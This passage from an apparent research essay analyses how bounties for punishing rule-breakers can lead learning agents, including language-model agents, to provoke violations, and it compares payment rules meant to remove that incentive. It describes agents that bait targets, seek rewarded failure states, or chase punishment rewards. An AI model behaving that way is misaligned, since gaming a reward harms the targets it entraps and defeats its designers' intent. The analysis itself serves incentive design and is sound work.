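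In a 2011 online discussion of *Profit-Seeking Punishment Corrupts Norm Obedience*, Xiao wondered whether rewards other than money would have the same effect on punishment. This question matters for language-model agents that benefit from reporting a rival because doing so removes a competitor.

### The same fee with a different motive

Paying enforcers changes both why and how often they punish. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, isolated the motive by keeping the target's payoffs the same. They ran a three-player game with 883 people in the United Kingdom. The target chooses between a communal project, which pays all three players £8 each, and an exclusive one, which pays the target and one other player £12 each and the third player £6. Before this choice, the enforcer decides whether to add a fee to the exclusive project of £2 each for the two players who gain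 from it. Even with the fee, the target earns £10 from the exclusive project, more than from the communal one.

In one version, the exclusive project leaves out the enforcer, so the fee protects the enforcer's own income. In the other, it leaves out a bystander, and the enforcer would have to pay the fee as well. The fee that protected the enforcer's income had no effect; 47% of targets chose the communal project without it and 48% with it. The fee that protected the bystander raised the share from 39% to 55%.

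Part of this contrast arises because, without a fee, targets were more considerate when the player at risk was the enforcer, who had just chosen not to threaten them. With a fee in place, the two versions differed by only about 7 percentage points.

Nosenzo and colleagues explain the results by weighing money against stigma. A target prefers the exclusive project if

$$4 - f > k \cdot S,$$

where 4 is the extra income in pounds, $f$ is the fee, $S$ is how much less appropriate people consider the exclusive project than the communal one, and $k$ is how much the target cares about this. They measured $S$ by asking people who had not yet learned their role to guess how others would rate each choice on a five-point scale. A self-interested fee lowered the average gap from 1.76 points to 0.62, while a fee for the bystander's benefit raised it from 1.11 to 1.41.

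For example, a target with $k = 2.5$ who faces a self-interested enforcer chooses the communal project when there is no fee, because the stigma of 4.4 outweighs the £4 gain. The fee reduces the gain to £2 and the stigma to about 1.6, so the target switches to the exclusive project. If the fee protects a bystander, the same target does the reverse. About 13% of targets in the experiment responded perversely to a self-interested enforcer's fee, choosing the exclusive project only when the fee applied. Only 4% did so when the fee protected a bystander.

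The self-interested enforcer in this game doesn't collect the fee and loses £2 when the target chooses the exclusive project, so it wants the target to comply. An enforcer who earns a bounty would want the target not to comply, which might weaken the message of punishment further, though the experiment did not test that. *The motive matters* (2024), the published version of the study, adds that the message was somewhat weaker when punishing cost the enforcer less.

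People's beliefs about an enforcer's motives may also affect how they treat others. In *Severity over source*, Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler (2026) let people steal points and then face punishment by the victim or an observer. Those who thought the punisher wanted to harm them were later less generous to a stranger, and harsher punishment was associated with that belief. These findings are correlations, and nobody in the game earned a bounty for punishing.

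### Whether these enforcers could provoke violations

The enforcers in the games of Alam and Rai could not have baited their targets, because their only move came after the target had chosen. In the repeated game, targets never faced the same enforcer twice in a row. The enforcers also had no reason to bait anyone, because they earned the bonus even for punishing generous targets. In the games of Xiao and of Xiao and Tan, punishment came after the sender's message, so it could not have caused the sender to lie.

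Nosenzo and colleagues' game is a partial exception, because the enforcer moves first. The threat of a fee caused 13% of targets to choose selfishly but prevented 14% from doing so, so threatening everyone would not have increased violations overall. An enforcer that earned a bounty and could recognise the first group might threaten them to provoke violations. In this game, the enforcer lost money when targets chose selfishly, so it had no reason to try.

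### Telling distrust from entrapment

In the first experiment of Alam and Rai, a bounty was followed by a rise in violations from about 41 to 51 per 100 targets, with no baiting. If violations rise after a bounty is introduced among artificial agents, that alone therefore doesn't show that the enforcers have learned to entrap. The test proposed earlier, which compares a trained enforcer with a passive one, removes this effect only if the targets have the same information about pay in both runs.

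An experimenter could separate distrust from entrapment by varying what enforcers earn independently of what targets are told about it. Distrust would raise violations among targets who are told of a bounty, even if their enforcers earn nothing. Entrapment would raise violations near enforcers that had trained with a bounty, even if the targets know nothing about it. Timing would also help distinguish the two, because people shared less from the first round, whereas enforcers that learn by trial and error need many encounters to discover baiting.

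Distrust can also lead to violations that look deliberately provoked. Muñoz Herrera and Nikiforakis, in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, link people's suspicions about a punisher's motives to their willingness to retaliate. If retaliating breaks a rule, an enforcer could collect one bounty for punishing a target and another for punishing the target's retaliation, without having planned the second violation.

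A bounty could increase violations by reducing enforcement. In *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* (Rai, 2022), a bonus cut people's willingness to punish unfair offers nearly in half, though large enough payments restored it. Rai's later experiments with Alam found the opposite, so a small bounty may discourage human enforcers in some settings and not in others. Recording how often enforcers punish the violations they see would show whether a bounty had discouraged them.

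### Agents that learn only from reward

Targets in the berry game learn only from reward, and neither the pixels they see nor the points they receive show what an enforcer earns. A bounty can therefore affect them only by changing what enforcers do, so they should not show the immediate fall in sharing that Alam and Rai found in people.

Such an agent might even respond in the opposite way to people. If it played the $20 game repeatedly with enforcers who punished at the rates from the second experiment, a $10 fine would lead it never to share, because it would earn more by keeping the money with either kind of enforcer. With a $22 fine and a paid enforcer, it would average $4.94 by sharing and $4.16 by keeping the money. With an unpaid enforcer, it would average $8.24 by sharing and $8.78 by keeping the money. At the higher fine, it would therefore learn to share only with paid enforcers.

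Unfair punishment can still discourage such an agent from complying. If a bounty led enforcers to punish compliant agents much more and violators only a little more, complying would protect agents less and violations would rise. The agent would learn this from its own losses, without considering the enforcer's motives. Verification makes this outcome less likely.

People in Xiao's experiment discounted punishment that brought the punisher a profit. Agents that infer the rules from punishment, such as those of Vinitsky and colleagues, could be misled by it, because their classifier has no information about what an enforcer earned and would treat it like any other punishment.

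Language-model agents are more likely than these agents to respond as people do. They can read that an enforcer earns a bounty, and they learned from text written by people, many of whom distrust such arrangements. A model might therefore comply less from the first encounter, as the human targets did. None of these experiments included language models, and the models in earlier sections differed so much from one another in how they reacted to punishment and to others' cheating that the effect would have to be measured separately for each model.

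## Payment rules that remove the incentive to provoke

A designer can keep rewarding enforcers for punishing violations and still remove the incentive to provoke them, as long as enforcers also lose something when a violation occurs. The simplest rule penalizes an enforcer for every violation, whether or not it catches the violator.

### Charging for violations

If the charge is $d$ points, an extra violation still brings the enforcer $pb$ on average but now costs it $d$. Baiting yields

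$$(q_1 - q_0)(pb - d) - c.$$

In the worked example, bait costs 2 points and raises the chance of a violation by 0.3, and the enforcer catches 80% of violators for a bounty of 15. A charge of 12 points per violation cancels the expected income from an extra violation, so the enforcer loses the 2 points it spent on bait. Any charge above 5.3 points would make this bait unprofitable, but designers seldom know how little an enforcer's bait costs, and at 12 points even free bait earns nothing. If the enforcer caught every violator, the charge would have to be 15, the full bounty.

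The charge doesn't weaken the incentive to punish. By the time an enforcer has a marked target in front of it, it has lost the 12 points whether or not it punishes, and a hit still earns 15.

Charging the enforcer also removes its incentive to withhold enforcement. The lenient enforcer in the earlier example punished one violation in four, and its target kept breaking the rule in half of their encounters. The enforcer earned 1.9 points per encounter without a charge, but loses 4.1 with one.

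An enforcer that catches 80% of violators only breaks even under this charge, and one that catches fewer loses points. A fixed payment of 0.6 points per encounter would restore what an enforcer that never baits used to earn. Because this payment doesn't depend on violations, it gives the enforcer no reason to cause them.

Whether the charge removes the profit from baiting depends on who pays it. If eight enforcers split it equally, each pays 1.5 points per violation, and the one that laid the bait gains 1.15 points per attempt because it keeps the whole bounty while the others pay seven eighths of the charge. Charging all eight the full 12 points removes the profit again, but then each enforcer pays mostly for violations it had no part in. In an episode with 100 violations, each would lose 1,200 points, and a learning algorithm would struggle to pick out the few violations that depended on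 its own bait.

Charging only the nearest enforcer avoids that noise but gives enforcers a reason to stay away from areas where violations are likely. An enforcer that catches only half of the violators in an area loses an average of 4.5 points per violation, so it does better to patrol somewhere easier. An enforcer might also drive likely violators into a neighbour's area. Adamson and Rentschler interviewed police officers who said they did not have to reduce crime, only get it out of their jurisdiction.

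The designer also needs a count of violations that doesn't come from the enforcers. In the berry game, the software marks every violator. If enforcers supplied the count, they would leave out violators who got away and pay the charge only on those they punished. A bounty of 15 with a charge of 12 would then amount to a bounty of 3, and free bait would be profitable again.

Police forces often judge themselves by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they count as solved, usually because they have arrested or charged someone. This measure doesn't discourage baiting, even though it penalizes a force for every uncaught offender. An enforcer that catches five violators in ten has a rate of 50%. If it provokes ten more violations and catches nine of those violators, its rate rises to 70%. The measure also gives police a reason to frame people. Adamson and Rentschler cite a *Miami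 Herald* report in which an officer told an internal inquiry about orders to arrest Black people with records and pin unsolved burglaries on them to reach a rate of 100%.

### Payments that cancel out over a cycle

An earlier version of this problem appeared in reinforcement learning in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They gave it extra reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point (Klassen, 2016, lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). An enforcer that provokes a violation and then punishes it does something similar, because it is rewarded for punishing the violation but not penalised for provoking it.

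Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a remedy called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For an enforcer, the potential could be $-b$ for each unpunished violation. When a violation occurs, the enforcer loses $\gamma b$. It receives $(1-\gamma)b$ on every step that the violation stays unpunished, and $b$ when it punishes the violator. If the punishment comes $k$ steps after the violation, the discounted total is

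$$-\gamma b + \sum_{t=1}^{k-1} \gamma^t (1-\gamma)\,b + \gamma^k b = -\gamma b + (\gamma - \gamma^k)\,b + \gamma^k b = 0.$$

With a bounty of 15 points, a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 50 steps, the enforcer loses 14.85 points at the violation, receives 0.15 on each of the next 49 steps, and collects the 15-point bounty at the end. Discounted to the time of the violation, the small payments are worth 5.77 points in total and the bounty 9.08, which together equal the initial loss. An enforcer that provokes a violation therefore has a net loss equal to the points it gave up as bait.

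The sum is zero only if the same agent bears the loss and collects the bounty, and the designer uses that agent's own discount factor. An agent that did not discount would gain 7.5 points from this cycle, because it would value the instalments and the bounty in full.

Unfortunately, potential-based shaping also removes any lasting reason to punish when punishing loses the enforcer points. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) showed in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that shaping changes an agent's total return from any sequence of events by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Suppose there is already one unpunished violation, and the enforcer would lose 3 points by punishing it. The enforcer gets 15 − 3 = 12 points if it punishes at once, and 0.15 points per step forever if it never punishes. Those smaller rewards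 add up to 15 points after discounting, so the enforcer does better to leave the violator alone.

The instalments cause the problem, because without them the scheme would be almost the same as a charge of 15 points per violation, which preserves the reason to punish. But the mathematical guarantee depends on the instalments.

Devlin and Kudenko express this guarantee in terms of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. So if leaving punishment to others was an equilibrium before shaping, it remains one afterwards.

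*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse that any extra reward of a different form may change the equilibria of some game. *ARMS* (2026) proved that in deterministic games the equilibria are also preserved if each agent's new rewards rank the possible courses of events in the same order as its old ones. A designer whose agents currently have no reason to punish wants to change the equilibria, so a payment that is guaranteed to preserve them doesn't help.

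Shaping can still affect which equilibrium agents find. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where two agents could take a safe reward of 9 points or try to coordinate, gaining 10 if they succeeded and losing 10 if they failed. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate in 72% of runs. Potentials that favoured coordination raised this to 100%, while potentials that favoured failure lowered it to zero, and the agents took the safe reward. So if an enforcer already gains enough from others' compliance to make punishing worthwhile, shaping could help it discover this sooner.

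In another version, the agents received rewards for entering particular states, and these rewards were not based on potentials. Entering the state in which coordination had failed earned them 30 points, and they learned to fail on purpose. The game involved no punishment, but it shows directly that learning agents will seek out a bad outcome if the reward for reaching it is large enough.

### Paying only for violations that would have happened anyway

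A designer could instead withhold the bounty for violations that the enforcer caused. If targets break the rule in 35 of every 100 encounters with a baiting enforcer and in 5 of every 100 with a passive one, the designer pays the baiting enforcer 5/35 of the bounty for each catch, or about 2.1 points. The baiting enforcer makes seven times as many catches but receives a seventh of the bounty for each. It therefore earns 0.6 points per encounter, the same as an enforcer that never baits, and has also spent 2 points on bait.

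Courts that recognise an entrapment defence have a cruder remedy than a payment rule, since the enforcer loses the whole case if the defence succeeds and nothing if it fails. A designer who can rerun the game can adjust the payment in small steps, and doesn't need the target to complain.

Judging each catch by a single rerun would be a mistake, however. If the designer paid for a catch only when the target also broke the rule in a rerun with a passive enforcer, even an honest enforcer would lose 95% of its bounties, because its targets break the rule only 5% of the time in the rerun. Baiting would still raise an enforcer's average income from 0.03 to 0.21 points, before the cost of bait, because more catches mean more chances that a rerun happens to contain a violation. Using the same random numbers in both runs would help, since a target that breaks the rule by chance in one run would then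 often do so in the other. Otherwise, the designer has to estimate violation rates over many encounters.

This takes a lot of work because each estimate requires thousands of saved states from before the enforcer began to influence its targets, as in the test described earlier, and the designer would have to repeat the estimates as enforcers and targets learn.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a related training method. The designer labels part of the environment "delicate", meaning that the agent should not use it as a means to an end. Training rewards the agent only for effects of its actions that don't pass through that part. For an enforcer, the delicate part would be the target's decision to break the rule. An enforcer can earn more bounties by making violations more likely or by catching a larger share of them, and training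 would reward it only for catching a larger share.

One way to remove the incentive to provoke is to calculate the enforcer's reward as if its targets behaved as they do near a passive enforcer. In that calculation, the target violates 5% of the time whatever the enforcer does, so baiting only lowers the enforcer's reward, but patrolling in a better place still raises it.

But deterrence also works through the target's decision, so an enforcer trained this way gets no credit for making targets more careful. If two patrol routes yield equally many catches, it has no reason to choose the one that deters more violations. It can also still provoke violations by accident. For example, if it eats the harmless berries because it is hungry, it leaves its neighbours with taboo ones.

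### Rewarding the group's success

Another approach is to pay every agent according to how well the group does. In the berry game, each punishment takes 35 points from the target and gives the enforcer 15, so the group loses 20. If each of the eight agents received an equal share of the total, an enforcer would lose 2.5 points for every violation it provoked and punished.

The enforcer would also lose 2.5 points for punishing a violation it had not provoked. The group recovers that loss only if the target later breaks the rule less often, and the enforcer has to learn this from a reward that also depends on everything the other seven agents do. Rewarding the enforcer for group outcomes therefore removes the profit from baiting but makes the value of punishing hard to learn.

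Tang and colleagues compared their own method with several others, including a payment of this kind. Each agent had one network for ordinary actions and another for choosing whom to punish, and training rewarded both for the group's total. The method failed to produce cooperation in any of four social dilemmas. Another method, D3C, lets agents mix their rewards with one another's. It worked in two of the games, but in a hunting game its agents tended to wait until the last few steps, and in a foraging game they did worse than agents that learned independently.

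The method that did best, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, gives agents no bounty and no share of the group's reward. Each agent keeps its own score, minus what it loses by punishing others and being fined by them. Each agent follows a fixed three-step rule for when to punish, rather than learning this by trial and error.

First, each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt its own score most. The network assigns higher probabilities to more harmful actions, and any action with an above-average probability counts as a defection. Once trained, the network stays fixed. The agent then sets the fine in proportion to the harm. In a public goods game where agents could contribute part of their token, the method imposed the full fine for contributing nothing, 79% of the fine for contributing a tenth and 70% for contributing a fifth. The agent punishes every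 defection at first, then punishes less often if the other agent's defections don't decline.

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the group's total reward in each game.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Always punishes detected defections | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |
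| Untrained network identifies defections | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from identifying defections correctly. Adjusting the frequency made almost no difference when the other agents could learn, because they soon stopped defecting. It saved money only against scripted opponents that ignored the fines.

The rule helps prevent entrapment because punishing always lowers the punisher's own payoff. There is no bounty, so an agent that provokes a defection gains nothing and must then punish it at a loss. Because the rule is fixed, agents also can't learn to avoid that loss by refusing to punish, which is how standard learners end up free-riding. By contrast, LPOLA, a method that rewards punishing, did worse than independent learners in three of the four games. Tang and colleagues attribute this to agents pursuing that reward at the expense of the game itself.

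The fixed rule also has weaknesses. An agent can punish only the defectors it can see, and it still learns where to go, so it could keep away from them to avoid the loss it takes when it punishes, as enforcers do when they avoid trouble spots. The rule also favours stubborn targets. Under its formula, a target whose defections never decline would be punished for only about one defection in nine after ten rounds of adjustment. Tang and colleagues did not test whether a learning target could learn to exploit this.

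The method also treats anything that lowers an agent's score as a defection, including acts a designer may not want to forbid, such as a rival gathering food by permitted means. To enforce a written rule, a designer would have to replace the trained network with an independent check. Agents would also need some other reason to punish when doing so lowers their own scores, since the fixed rule works only while its designer controls the agents.

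### Salaries and small bounties

Police forces mostly pay salaries. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered two ways to keep enforcers honest: pay them by results, or pay them well and monitor them, so that they have a good job to lose. Becker and Stigler preferred payment by results.

A salary sets the bounty to zero, so the enforcer earns nothing from punishing or baiting, and baiting still costs it $c$. But a learning agent can't learn from a reward that stays the same whatever it does, so the salary would have to depend on some monitored duty, such as patrolling a route or firing at every marked agent within range. A payment for patrolling doesn't increase when targets break the rule, whereas a payment for each marked agent hit would reintroduce the bounty.

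People can enforce rules without a bounty partly because some of them want to punish wrongdoers. *Punitive Police?* (Dharmapala, Garoupa and McAdams, 2015) models police hiring when the public sets the wage and applicants differ in how much they value punishment. At a low wage, only the most punitive apply, and they punish on weaker evidence than the public would like. In the model, the public often does best to hire them anyway and let courts with more moderate preferences decide who is guilty.

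Vinitsky and colleagues gave their learning agents an internal reward for punishing, an artificial version of this taste for punishment. An enforcer with such a reward has a reason to provoke violations even on a fixed salary, because each violation gives it another chance to punish. A court that only checks whether the accused is guilty would not stop the enforcer from provoking violations.

Salaried enforcers may also take bribes. In the basic model of *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001), enforcers receive no reward for reporting an offender and face no penalty for corruption. For example, an offender facing a $10,000 fine pays the enforcer $7,000 to keep quiet. The paper does not consider provoked offences, but a $7,000 bribe would be a strong incentive to provoke one. A salary therefore removes the profit from entrapment only if targets have no way to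 pay enforcers.

A small bounty is a middle option between a salary and a large bounty. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, a net gain of 2 points per punished defector was enough for every population to learn to cooperate. In the worked example, a bounty that small would bring in only 0.48 points per baited encounter, less than the 2 points the bait costs. The two games use different scales, so the comparison only suggests that a small bounty would work, but it seems wasteful to pay 15 points if 2 would do. Designers could start low and raise the bounty only until enforcers punish reliably.

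A small bounty doesn't deter baiting when bait is free. It also leaves room for bribery, because the target loses much more than the enforcer gains. If the target would lose 35 points and the enforcer would gain 2, any bribe between those amounts benefits both. Landes and Posner saw the same drawback in a tax on enforcers' income.

Designers can also cap the number of bounties. The enforcer that could profitably bait a slow learner 59 times, for about 43 points, would earn only 1.6 points and stop if it were limited to one bounty per target, though it could still bait every newcomer once. A cap on total bounties works only if ordinary violations are frequent enough to reach it. Otherwise, the enforcer can provoke violations to collect the remaining bounties.

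Larger bounties don't necessarily deter more violations. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* argues that when a single enforcer is paid for each detection, some high levels of monitoring may be unattainable, because the enforcer anticipates that strong deterrence would cut its revenue.

### Why penalties for framing miss entrapment

Many proposals to prevent abuse rely on punishing enforcers who accuse the innocent. Polinsky and Shavell work out how large a reward such a penalty can support. An enforcer who frames someone collects the reward $r$ unless investigators discover the truth, which happens with probability $q$. In that case the enforcer forfeits the reward and pays a fine $f$. Framing is unprofitable as long as

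$$r \le \frac{q f}{1 - q}.$$

In the main example, investigators discover 6% of framings and the fine is $10,000, so a reward prevents framing only if it is at most $638. Preventing bribery would take a reward of $8,000, because an enforcer turns down a bribe only if reporting the offender pays well enough. No single reward prevents both, and the best one in this example is $638, which leaves offenders paying bribes of about $7,500. If the numbers are changed so that bribery does more harm than framing, the best reward rises to $9,600. Enforcers then refuse bribes from the guilty but can extort money from the innocent by threatening to frame them.

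If the enforcer provokes a real violation, investigators looking for an innocent victim will not find one, so $q$ is zero and the formula allows no reward. Raising the fine to $100,000 would lift the safe reward for framing to about $6,400, but the safe reward for provocation would stay at zero. The only remaining deterrent is the cost of the bait, which in the worked example makes baiting unprofitable at bounties below 8.3 points.

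A heavier penalty for punishing the wrong agent can make entrapment more attractive relative to ordinary enforcement. Suppose an enforcer gets 15 points for each punishment, including mistaken ones, and punishes the wrong agent in one ordinary case out of five. An ordinary case is worth 13 points on average if the penalty is 10 points per mistake, but only 5 if the penalty is 50. A provoked case is worth 15 either way, because the enforcer saw who broke the rule.

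In Adamson and Rentschler's model, officers divide their effort between patrolling and investigating. The level of incentives that minimises crime isn't the best one for innocent people, because raising bonuses at that point increases wrongful punishments. Officers in the model can't provoke offences. If they could, they would be able to earn bonuses without risking a reprimand or putting effort into an investigation.

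Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar substitution. They conclude, to their own surprise, that the state should not punish enforcers for extorting money from innocent people by threatening to frame them. If the penalty made extortion unprofitable, enforcers would frame people instead and collect the reward, which is worse for the victims. They add that this conclusion may not hold if enforcers have to work to create opportunities for framing, or if victims can't tell which threats are serious. Before penalizing one abuse, a designer should therefore check which others would remain profitable.

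A penalty works against entrapment if it applies to provocation itself. In the worked example, baiting gains the enforcer 1.6 points per attempt, so the penalty must exceed 16 points to outweigh the gain if inspectors recognise one attempt in ten, and 160 if they recognise one in a hundred. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a state can't fine enforcers more than they own, but it can make dismissal a larger penalty by paying higher wages. The designer of a learning agent can subtract any number of points, but if inspectors recognise only one attempt in a hundred, the agent might bait dozens of targets before it is first penalised.

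Inspectors would also have to avoid penalising honest enforcers. A single rerun is weak evidence, so it is more reliable to judge an enforcer's whole policy, using the earlier comparison with a passive enforcer. If the policy clearly raises violations, it can be penalised or withdrawn. A designer can do this before paying the enforcer any bounties.
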